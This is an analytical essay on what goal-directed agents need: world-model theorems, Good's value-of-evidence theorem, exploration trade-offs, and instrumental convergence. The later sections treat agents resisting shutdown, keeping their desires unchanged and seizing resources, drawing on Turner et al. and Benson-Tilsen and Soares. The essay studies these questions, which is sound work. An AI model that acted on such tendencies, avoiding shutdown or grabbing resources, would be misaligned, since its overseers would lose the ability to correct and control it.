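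The proof relies on either-or goals. If a competent robot fetches the engineer instead of mending the machine, then fetching the engineer can't be much less likely to succeed. An observer can design many such choices and use the robot's decisions to measure a probability.

Suppose a flower bed is either dry or wet. Opening a sticky valve makes a dry bed wet with probability 0.7, and a wet bed dries out again in time. The agent has to open the valve on dry soil ten times, and its first action must commit it to the valve working either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. "More than *k*" is the better choice when *k* is low. The chance of more than six successes is about 65%, but the chance of more than seven is only about 38%, so the best possible agent switches to "at most *k*" at *k* = 7. An observer can divide 7 by ten to get the valve's probability, 0.7, without seeing the valve or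 waiting for the agent to open it.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 is less informative, because it can sometimes take the worse bet. In this example it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. But if it has the same failure rate when the task is to open the valve a hundred times, it must switch somewhere between 68 and 72. Long goals leave less room for being wrong about the valve. If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* is the observer's estimate, the general bound is

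|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of one half, a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 201 must be accurate to within 0.05. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must be just as accurate if it can do that for goals of depth 2,001. The theorem guarantees less about rare events, because an error can be small compared with 1 and still be many times larger than the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and know nothing about a valve that bursts once in ten thousand uses.

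An agent that looks only one step ahead needs to know something useful about causes, namely which of its actions works best, but it doesn't need to know how well any of them works. If its goal is to make a dry bed wet at the next step, opening the valve may be better than waiting, whether the valve works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect one-step choices put no limits on what any particular probability could be.

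The team also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, yet the method still worked fairly well. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their experience, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. It is not independent evidence that agents built without a model will acquire one.

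An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach many goals in one environment than to cope with changes to that environment. Suppose each state of a garden includes whether it is raining and whether the grass is wet. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how its actions lead from one state to the next. It doesn't need to know whether, within a state, the rain causes the wet grass or the wet grass causes the rain, unless someone might interfere with only one of them.

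### Agents that randomise, forget or see only part of the world

The 2025 theorem assumes that agents see everything and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. Agents that randomise still need a model, although the one an observer can recover from them is less accurate. The proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents that can handle choices between just two sequences of steps, even if they aren't good at every goal of a given depth.

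*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a more realistic limit on its average regret over a set of tests. In the resulting bound, one part of the error shrinks as the tests get longer. Another part is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink, so the bound no longer guarantees that long tests will make up for poor performance.

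Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of their surroundings. An observer generally can't recover the hidden workings of such an environment, because different workings can produce the same observations. The agent needs a memory that separates situations with different prospects. For example, two water tanks may look alike from outside, but a gardener has to remember which one he emptied yesterday to bet correctly on whether water will come out.

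All of these tests are limited in what they can reveal. Knowing that a valve works 70% of the time doesn't settle whether a bed that stayed dry today *would* have got wet if the gardener had used a can. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance doesn't generally require answers to such questions about what would have happened. A theorem of this type also can't show that an agent draws distinctions that its tasks never test. For example, the bell-ringer may not know what the bell is made of, and ringing it once wouldn't reveal this.

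### Having a model and seeking one

Richens and his co-authors say in both papers that a capable agent "must have learned" a model, but learning plays no part in the proofs. Each proof starts from a finished policy, a complete rule for what the agent would do in every situation, and extracts a model from it. An engineer could have written the policy. It could even be an enormous table that lists the right action for each goal and situation, with nothing resembling imagining the consequences. The result isn't trivial, because the extracted probabilities have to be close to the true ones, and a random policy would fail. But Richens and his colleagues say clearly that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

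Agents can get their models in many ways. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in terms of causes, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in distinguishing agents that adapt through evolution, through experience, through planning, or by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations without any animal investigating the causes of cold. They also mention satellite navigation systems, which are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves. Such a system can have a detailed map because its designers put one there, and it doesn't look for new roads.

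AI developers have taken the 2025 theorem as a reason to supply a world model themselves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it to support training language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, then using those predictions to improve agents. An agent can thus benefit from a world model that its developers sought, without wanting one itself.

The theorems support the first of the four claims that the argument from having ends could be making, that knowledge is a condition of success, for agents that succeed across a wide range of goals or changes. They don't show that every agent has a reason to *get* this knowledge. An agent that meets the theorems' assumptions already has it, so it may have less reason than a less capable agent to look for more. If the gardener can already choose the right footwear after any change to the garden, studying the sprinkler won't help him choose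 better.

Neither theorem applies to the bell-ringer, who has one goal, a familiar rope, and less than a minute in which anything could change. The gardener is a less obvious case because his project is long, but the 2025 theorem is about agents that can reach many different goals, and he has only one. If the weather were always the same and no pests ever came, he could keep the garden alive for ten years by watering it every evening, without knowing why that worked. He needs to understand causes because there will be droughts, fungus and blocked pipes, and this makes him more like the agents in the 2024 theorem. Even then, he only has to cope with changes that are likely to threaten the garden, and he can ignore causes unrelated to them.

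If the gardener lacks the knowledge he needs, watching the garden may not provide it. Richens and Everitt point out that observations alone generally don't reveal which of two correlated things causes the other. Finding out requires either further assumptions or data from cases in which something intervened. He could try an experiment or read about somebody else's.

Richens and colleagues add that some environments are too complex or unpredictable for anyone to model accurately in advance. Without a good enough model, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks there, so they think it will have to do some of its learning while it acts. This gives some agents a reason to seek knowledge, provided that the improvement in their choices is likely to outweigh what they give up to learn.

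## When is it worth finding out more?

Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate how much learning something would improve an agent's choices. It comes from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that others had similar ideas earlier. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson discussed the problem in 1931.

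### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose between several acts, and can first find out the answer to some question without giving anything up. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Good proved that finding out the answer first never lowers the agent's expected utility, as the agent calculates it before seeing the answer, and raises it unless the same act would be best whatever the answer was.

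For example, a farmer has to plant one of two crops. Crop A pays 10 if the soil is deep and nothing if it is shallow. Crop B pays 6 either way. She thinks deep and shallow soil are equally likely, so A is worth 5 on average and she should plant B. Then someone offers her a perfectly reliable soil test. If the soil is deep, she will plant A and get 10, and if it is shallow, she will plant B and get 6. Before taking the test, she expects to get ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 from the crop. The test is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to her, so she should take it if it is free but shouldn't buy it for 3.

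If A paid 10 in deep soil and 7 in shallow soil, she would plant A whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. An unreliable test can also be worth nothing. With the original payoffs, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 1, but one that is right 60% of the time or less is worth nothing, because even good news wouldn't make A better than B.

The general formula, where *a* ranges over acts and *e* over the possible answers, is

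Σₑ *P*(*e*) maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *P*(*e*) *EU*(*a* | *e*).

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take the act that looks best now. Its expected utility is the average of what it would be worth after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is.
2. After any particular answer, the agent can still choose this act, and will switch only to something at least as good.
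3. So looking first does at least as well after every answer, and therefore at least as well on average. It does strictly better on average if no single act is best after every answer.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax policy in each state. It can do at least as well as with a single national policy, since it could choose that policy for every state. Leonard Savage, whose version of decision theory Good used, put the point more simply: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

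The theorem is about expectations, so it allows for bad luck. A true report can still mislead someone into a worse choice. What the theorem rules out is that an agent could foresee being worse off on average, provided that the following assumptions hold:

- The agent maximises expected utility and has a definite probability for each state of the world.
- Looking is free. It costs no money, time or opportunity, and it doesn't change which acts are available or how good their outcomes would be.
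- Neither looking nor acting changes which state the world is in. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
- The possible answers exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.
- The agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that the answer was true.
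- The agent is also certain that it will then choose the best act by its new beliefs, and that its goals will stay the same.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) mentions a further technical condition, countably additive priors. Roughly, this means an agent's probabilities must still add up properly when there are infinitely many possibilities.

The theorem implies that every agent that meets these conditions has a reason to accept free evidence that might change its choice. How strong that reason is, and what the agent has reason to learn, depend on its goals. The bell-ringer will pull the rope whatever she learns about the weather or the history of the church, so learning about them is worth nothing to her, even if it is free. If there were two ropes and one might be frayed, a glance at them would be worth something. The theorem covers only free evidence, and an agent that goes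 looking for evidence nearly always gives something up.

### When looking has side effects

Most of the well-known exceptions keep expected utility and drop one of the other assumptions. The simplest exception is when evidence takes time to get. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, remarks that nobody should think for long before braking at a red light. Similarly, if the farmer has to wait for the soil test, and planting late loses a quarter of either crop, she expects only 6 after the test, which is what she would get by planting B today. If the delay were longer, she would do worse by waiting than by planting B today.

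Knowledge can also do harm when other people know that one has it. Wheeler describes a game due to Martin Osborne, which can be recast with an investor and a manager. The investor can trust the manager or play safe. The manager can cooperate or cheat in one of two ways. Only one way of cheating will work, and neither player knows which. If the investor trusts and the manager cooperates, each gets 2. If the manager cheats a trusting investor, he gets 3 if he picks the right way and nothing otherwise. That averages 1.5, so he does better to cooperate. The investor knows this and trusts him.

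Now suppose the manager finds out which way of cheating works, and the investor knows that he has. The manager would certainly cheat, so the investor plays safe, and the manager gets at most 1.5. He would have been better off refusing to find out, but only because the investor knows. If he could find out in secret, the investor would still trust him and he would get 3.

Bargaining can go wrong in the same way. Used-car dealers know which of their cars are bad, so buyers who fear paying a good car's price for a bad one may not buy at all. Wheeler notes that making the dealers as ignorant as the buyers could in principle restore trade. Ignorance can also protect people from threats, since a robber has less reason to threaten a shopkeeper if he knows the shopkeeper doesn't have the combination to the safe. In all these cases everyone can be maximising expected utility, but the theorem assumes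 that learning won't change what other people do, and here it does.

Even a friendly predictor can give you a reason to avoid evidence. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who has predicted which of two boxes you would take without further information, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone offers you a note about which box holds the dollar, and the note is 90% likely to be correct. You can expect the whole dollar if you don't read the note, but only 90 cents if you do, because you will then follow it.

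Doubt about one's own reasoning causes a different problem. In one of Neth's examples, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. She should decline, because betting loses 50 cents on average. Seeing the first toss wouldn't help her, because the tosses are independent. But she suspects that if she saw heads, she might commit the gambler's fallacy, become confident that tails was due and bet on it. If the chance that she would make this mistake is *ε*, looking at the first toss costs her *ε*/2 dollars on average, so she should look away.

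In a second example the coin may be biased, so Ann does learn something from the first toss. If she reasons well, she will make a modest bet worth ⅓ on average. If she overreacts, she will make a reckless one that loses 2 on average. Looking at the toss is a bad idea if she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven. This is true even if she never reasons badly, as long as she thinks she might, and Neth argues that any agent with a body or a machine that can malfunction should think so.

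Neth uses this to explain why teachers mark essays without seeing the names and why investors may be wise not to check their shares every day. Some decision theorists reject rivals to expected utility because those rivals sometimes recommend refusing free evidence, which these theorists think a good theory should never do. Neth replies that expected utility sometimes recommends this too, once we drop the assumption that agents are certain they will reason well. That seems right, though an agent with these doubts also has a reason to improve its reasoning, and it will have to avoid fewer facts as it becomes more reliable.

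Some ends, such as enjoying a detective novel or being surprised by a party, require ignorance. Schwarz counts the novel as a counterexample to the theorem, since a plot summary would spoil it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, say instead that the summary isn't free, because knowing the plot makes reading the book less enjoyable. Either way, the reader can still be maximising expected utility. She partly wants not to know the plot, so she has a reason to keep herself from learning it.

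A blind medical trial is a slightly different case. The doctor wants to know whether the drug works, but she avoids finding out who received it because knowing might bias how she records the symptoms. So she avoids one fact to learn another more reliably. Even a doctor sure of her own impartiality might do this, since her colleagues would have less reason to be sure of it.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions. A glance is reliable only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. If the hand is at an even position, two of the three remaining positions are odd. So a glance always makes the wrong answer seem twice as likely as the right one. Suppose bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents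 and pay a dollar if they win. Someone who looks first will buy the losing bet every time, while someone who doesn't look will buy neither. The case is consistent with expected utility theory, but it depends on the disputed view that we can't always tell what our evidence is.

### Agents that don't maximise expected utility

The theorem allows for ordinary dislike of risk. If a second thousand dollars means less to someone than the first, we can build that into her utilities, and free evidence still can't hurt her on average. Lara Buchak has defended a kind of caution that we can't build into the utilities. On Buchak's theory, a person can value each additional dollar equally and still give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble.

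Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain the theory with a lottery of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 whichever ticket one holds. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. To value an option on Buchak's theory, one starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, the risky option is worth

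0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 ≈ $990,

so the agent prefers the safe option. An agent that maximised expected dollars would value the risky option at $1,090 and take it.

Now somebody offers to tell the cautious agent whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option gives her a ten in eleven chance of $2,000, which she values at about $1,653, so she will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to taking the risky option. She currently values that option at $10 less than the safe one, so she would refuse the information even though it is free. Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that evidence always brings some risk of misleading us, and that for some agents the likely gains don't make up for this risk.

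Peter Wakker proved that the problem affects any theory that violates the "sure-thing principle", not just Buchak's. Under this principle, outcomes common to two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. One way to avoid the problem is to make a plan and stick to it. If the cautious agent could resolve to take the safe option whatever she heard, the information would neither harm nor help her, because she would ignore it.

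Agents with imprecise beliefs can run into similar trouble. Bradley and Steele imagine two urns holding ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. You can make a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Since half the marbles are black and the urns are equally likely, the chance of black is ½ and the bet is worth 1.

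Suppose you could first learn which urn the coin chose. Someone with precise beliefs might still say ½ and make the bet. But if you refuse to put a number on something you know nothing about, your probability for black will now range from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. If you choose the option with the best worst case, you will decline the bet and get nothing. So you would pay almost 1 beforehand to avoid learning which urn it was. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless some other option is better on all the probabilities you take seriously. They prove that this rule never *requires* you to pay to avoid evidence, although it sometimes lets you.

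Evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence for, can also lead an agent to refuse information. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. The agent may look inside the box before choosing. An evidential agent expects to take everything after looking, whatever is inside. Taking everything would be evidence that the box is empty, so the agent would rather not look.

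### General laws or particular facts?

The argument from having ends was about knowledge of how causes work, but Good's theorem doesn't favour that kind of knowledge. Under the theorem, the value of evidence depends on how much it would improve the agent's choices, and a particular fact will often improve them more than a law of nature. For example, a gardener who knows all about fungi but not whether his own roses are infected should check the roses.

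Often neither kind of knowledge is worth anything without the other. Suppose the farmer knows that crop A pays 10 in one depth of soil and nothing in the other, but doesn't know whether it needs deep or shallow soil. Each is equally likely, and her own soil is equally likely to be deep or shallow. If she learns only the depth of her soil, or only what the crop needs, A still has an even chance of failing, so she should plant B as before. Each discovery alone is worth 0, but the two together are worth 2.

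General knowledge has an advantage when an agent can reuse it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that information becomes more valuable when an agent faces a further decision. This is easy to see when the decisions don't affect one another, because the information's value for each decision is never negative. Suppose a soil test costs 3 and is worth 2 to a farmer each time she plants in the same soil. She shouldn't buy it if she will plant only once, but she should if she will plant twice, because it is then worth 4.

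But the depth of the soil is a particular fact about one field. It is worth more to her the second time because it lasts, not because it is general, while a forecast of tomorrow's rain is out of date in two days. General knowledge is more useful when the agent moves around. A farmer who will work in twenty valleys can use what she knows about the crop in all of them, but has to test the soil in each. This is one reason to design artificial agents to store the two kinds of knowledge separately. *CauProphet* (2026) describes an agent that keeps causal explanations from one task to the next. For each new task, the agent checks which explanations apply and records the current facts afresh.

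Uncertainty about future tasks favors general knowledge for a similar reason. If a fact would be worth 2 in one of ten equally likely tasks and nothing in the others, it is worth 0.2 in advance, while a regularity worth 2 in all ten tasks is still worth 2. This fits the theorem that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for many purposes. The argument is weaker for an agent that knows what it will be doing, and it doesn't apply to the bell-ringer, who has only a minute and so no time to use anything twice.

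Knowing how things are related can also help an agent decide what to find out. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) models someone who wants to estimate several unknown quantities from a limited sample. If the quantities mostly vary together, knowing this lets him choose much better measurements. For instance, a gardener who knows that all his beds share one water table can measure the damp in one bed and infer the rest. If there is no such pattern, knowing how the quantities are related has no value, because the person would take the same measurements anyway. The value can also fall as the sample grows, presumably because someone who can measure nearly everything has less need to choose well. The model covers only how quantities vary together, and a gardener who wanted to drain the beds would also need to know what causes the damp.

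### Exploring and exploiting

Good's agent gathers evidence before it acts, but agents often have to learn by acting. They then must choose between *exploring*, which means trying something to find out how good it is, and *exploiting*, which means doing what seems best on present evidence. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) uses the Horizon Task, an experiment in which people choose between two slot machines. After four instructed plays, they get either one free choice or six. What they learn from the first free choice can help them only if they have five more to make.

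For example, the farmer might have no soil test and be able to learn about her soil only by planting A. If she has one year, she should plant B, which yields 6, rather than A, which yields 5 on average. If she has two years, she should try A first. Half the time she will get 10 twice, and the other half she will get nothing and then 6, which makes 13 on average, compared with 12 from planting B twice. Trying A first gives her 1 less on average than planting B in the first year, but 2 more on average in every later year. If she expects to farm forever but cares less about each successive year, trying A is still worthwhile as long as she cares more than a third as much about next year as about this one.

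After that one trial she has nothing more to learn about the soil and should stop experimenting. Real harvests also depend on the weather, so one bad year wouldn't be conclusive, and she would have to keep track of how much she had learned from each result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the exact solution for simple cases of this sort, which is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation and work back from the last choice to the first. But the number of possible belief states grows roughly as *h*²ⁿ for *n* options and *h* choices, so it soon becomes unmanageable. A much quicker method works if the agent goes on forever and discounts future rewards. It gives each option a score, the Gittins index, that combines the option's expected reward with what the agent might gain by learning about it. The agent then chooses the option with the highest score.

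*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) assumes that payoffs follow a bell curve and that the agent values each period at a fraction *γ* of the one before. If the agent is patient, meaning that *γ* is close to 1, an option's score is close to a figure that the agent believes has probability *γ* of exceeding the option's true average payoff. An agent with *γ* = 0.99 therefore rates an unfamiliar option almost as highly as it could plausibly deserve. As the agent tries the option, it becomes less uncertain and the score moves closer to its estimate of the average payoff, so exploration fades without a preset end date.

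*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports that an agent that discounts the future may choose optimally and still stop experimenting too early, settling permanently on the worse option. After a few bad harvests from A, for example, the farmer may reasonably switch to B for good. If the soil was deep and the weather was to blame, she will never find out, because planting B teaches her nothing about A. The survey also cites a proof that this doesn't happen with the corresponding rule for agents that don't discount the future. So a perfectly rational agent that is even slightly impatient can remain ignorant of something important to its goal, however long it lives.

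An agent could avoid this by never ceasing to explore, but that has its own dangers. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any environment they are in. Such an agent must keep trying everything forever, because anything it hasn't tried enough might turn out to be best. Eventually it will try something that destroys it, unless it has already lost the ability to try such things. The paper counts this loss as incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that *couldn't* bring about its own destruction would be unable to do very much. Requiring complete knowledge therefore conflicts with security even more sharply than wanting to leave the dark room did.

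The gardener doesn't need to go nearly that far. In his first spring he might plant a few beds differently to see which do best, since he has ten years to use the answer. But he shouldn't test an unknown weedkiller on the whole garden. Once he knows what works, he has little reason to keep experimenting until something changes, for example if a new disease appears or the climate gets drier. By the last summer even a new disease may not be worth studying, if the plants will survive it until autumn.

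## When is it worth making one's surroundings safer?

Thomas Hobbes thought that people keep seeking power even when they have enough to live well. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651) he describes "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. By power he means any present means to a future good, including money, friends and a good reputation. He thought some people seek more out of greed, but that even those who would be content with what they have can't be sure of keeping it unless they get more. His example is kings, who already have the most power and work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

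If Hobbes is right, someone with a modest end can have a reason to seek a great deal of power. But Hobbes's argument assumes that others may take what this person has and that getting more is the way to stop them. These assumptions are about the person's situation and don't follow from his having an end.

### Four kinds of security

The word "security" covers at least four things:

- staying in existence
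- having predictable surroundings
- being free from interference
- having control over others.

An agent can be safe from death, have predictable surroundings, be free from interference, or control others without having all four. A prisoner in solitary confinement may be in no danger of dying, and his days are predictable, but the guards interfere with nearly everything he wants to do. Nobody interferes with a woman sailing alone across the Atlantic, but she can't predict the weather. A king controls many people, and some of them want to kill him because of it.

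The gardener mainly needs a reliable supply of water and neighbours who don't dig up his plants. He has to stay alive only if nobody else would look after the garden, and he may not need to control anyone. The bell-ringer needs to exist without interference for less than a minute. Hobbes infers that someone who needs freedom from interference also needs control over others, but this follows only if control is the best available way to prevent interference.

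### A one per cent risk

Protecting a plan takes time, and things can go wrong in the meantime. Suppose each step of a project carries a 1% risk of a disaster that would end it for good. Ten steps of protective work, each carrying the same 1% risk, would cut the risk to 0.1% for every later step.

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and ten steps of work beforehand would cut that to 0.1%. If the project takes 100 steps, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, without protection and 0.99¹⁰ × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, with it. If the project takes only five steps, its chance is about 0.95 without protection and 0.90 with it. Protection is therefore worth building for the long project but not for the short one, where the ten extra steps add more risk than they remove.

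In this example, protection becomes worthwhile when the project is at least twelve steps long. When the risks are small, protective work is worth doing if the share of the later risk it removes is greater than the length of the protective work divided by the length of the project. Here the protective work takes ten steps and removes nine tenths of the risk, so the project has to be longer than 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1, steps. If the protective work took as long as the project, even perfect protection would gain the agent nothing.

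The rule applies to further protection too. Once the risk is down to 0.1% a step, spending another ten steps on protection before a 100-step project is worthwhile only if it removes more than a tenth of the remaining risk. For a 1,000-step project, it needs to remove only more than a hundredth. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that an agent with nothing better to do might go on strengthening its defences despite steeply declining returns, though the agent would need a very long project or no deadline.

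The bell-ringer has one step left, so protective work that takes a step can't help her. The gardener has thousands, and for him a fence or a water tank can easily be worth a week's work in the first spring. By the last week of the tenth year, building the same fence would be a waste of time.

### Agents with random desires

In these cases we know what the agent wants. Gallow asks what we could expect of a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. In Gallow's model, each complete way the world could go, including what the agent does, is assigned a random number for how much the agent would like it. The numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetrical around the same average. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

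The agent is as likely to prefer one as the other of any two acts, but some acts on a longer list can still be more likely than others to be the best. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages many random numbers, and such averages tend to be middling. The expected utility of an act with one certain result is a single random number, which is more likely to be very high or very low. So if the numbers all follow the same bell curve, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

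The effect can be small. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each depend on a coin toss between two results. The act with the certain result is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%. Gallow also proves that in any decision among three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being best, so random desires never make the choice among them nearly certain.

Gallow finds two other tendencies, one of which is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. It keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes. If the agent's desires are random, it will therefore keep them two times in three.

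The other tendency is towards having more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize every day, and taking one ends the game. If there are ten prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, the chance that it likes the first prize best is one in ten, so nine times in ten it will wait.

These results support only part of Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, since an agent may not foresee what it will choose once it can think better.

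A tendency to favor having more choices can also lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most possible courses of events begin with playing. Similarly, a tendency to leave less to chance need not lead an agent to make its surroundings predictable, because a plan to remove every person who might interfere could depend on how those people responded, which would be hard to predict.

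Critics object that Gallow's models leave out ways of improving one's position for later, although the things on Bostrom's list are useful because they do this. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, we can't infer how often the *best* plan begins with such an improvement.

Suppose an agent has two turns and faces ten lamps, all switched off. In each turn it can press one lamp's switch or do nothing. Alternatively, it can use the first turn to fetch a control panel and the second to set all ten lamps at once. Without the panel, it can reach only 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns. If it cares only about the final pattern, and ranks the patterns at random, its favourite will require the panel about 95% of the time.

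Gallow's model gives a similar result here, because fetching the panel leads to more choices. If the agent might also care about how it produces a pattern, there are 121 plans without the panel and 1,024 with it, so a plan with the panel is best about 89% of the time. But suppose the panel had only 121 settings, each for a pattern the agent couldn't otherwise reach. An agent that cared only about the final pattern would still fetch the panel about two-thirds of the time, while one with independent random desires about every detail of what it did would fetch it only half the time.

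The dispute depends largely on what we think desires are about. Gallow allows for desires about every detail of a course of events because a real agent might prefer not to take time away from what it is doing. That is possible, but it is hard to believe that we could infer *nothing* about whether an agent would like one course of events from its liking for another. Someone who loves a garden with 1,000 roses will almost certainly like one with 1,001. Most of the goals we have names for concern results, and people who have them are fairly indifferent between many ways of reaching those results. For agents with such goals, the objection seems right.

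### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study agents that care about which states they end up in, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, with a reward function that assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but a reward counts for only a fraction γ of what it would have counted for one step earlier.

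They define the power an agent has in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state *s*, *V*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The fraction converts a long-run total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of ½. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of ⅔, because the larger of two such rewards averages ⅔.

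The main theorem requires a symmetry in which one set of options contains a *copy* of another. Suppose that going left leads to one end state and going right leads to three. If a reward function makes left best, swapping the left state's reward with that of one of the right states makes right better than left. Every arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, and the two extra states on the right allow further arrangements that favour right. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an option if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the option as oppose it.

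An agent that could end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, could rank them from best to worst in 24 ways. Shutdown comes first in only six, so three quarters of the rankings give the agent a reason to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and loses them all if a ghost catches him.

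The theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to go either way at a simple fork, even if one path leads to a dead end, provided the rewards for all the states come independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues also have a result for agents that care about the future to any degree, but it requires a stricter symmetry, which fewer environments have.

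Seeking power, as they define it, can also be a waste of time. In their example, an agent chooses between a position with a power of ¾ and one with a power of ⅔. The first gives access to three end states, and the second gives quicker access to two of them. An agent with random rewards should take the quicker route two times in three, because it needs the more powerful position only if the third state is the best. Likewise, a traveller going to one of two nearby villages shouldn't go to a distant railway junction first just because more trains stop there.

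The count also depends on how finely we divide the end states. Suppose the agent keeps running in three outcomes and is shut down in three others, which differ in whether the garden is flourishing, neglected or dead. If we rank all six at random, a shutdown outcome comes first half the time. The gardener who leaves his plot to a trust cares about exactly these differences. So it matters whether the world can still go better or worse by the agent's standards after the agent is gone.

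Turner and colleagues also list as limits that their agents choose perfectly and can see the whole state of a finite environment, and that AI designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to many agents that don't choose perfectly. All of these results assume a way of choosing and a range of possible goals. They don't establish what goals agents will have or, as Thorstad stresses, whether agents would pursue something useful at the expense of everything else they value.

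### Taking what is useful

Resources could also make an agent safer by giving it something to fall back on. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. The agent allocates resources among the regions and acts separately in each one. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it uses there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent wants the final state of the universe to be as good as possible by its own standards, which it measures by adding up how good each region is.

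Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region that the agent doesn't care about. They call a series of actions there a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and uses up none permanently. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy at first but the panels later return that energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent can add a cheap lunch to its plan without making the result any worse, provided that the lunch uses only resources the plan had left idle.

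That result shows only that taking the resources doesn't harm the agent's goal. The agent has a reason to take them only if it also has some use for them. Suppose the gardener doesn't care about the next valley and could pump water from it using a spare pump. More water won't help his garden if his reservoir is always full, but he has a reason to take it if there may be a drought. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful agents will tend to take all the resources available, and that they will trade with others only as long as trade brings them more than force would.

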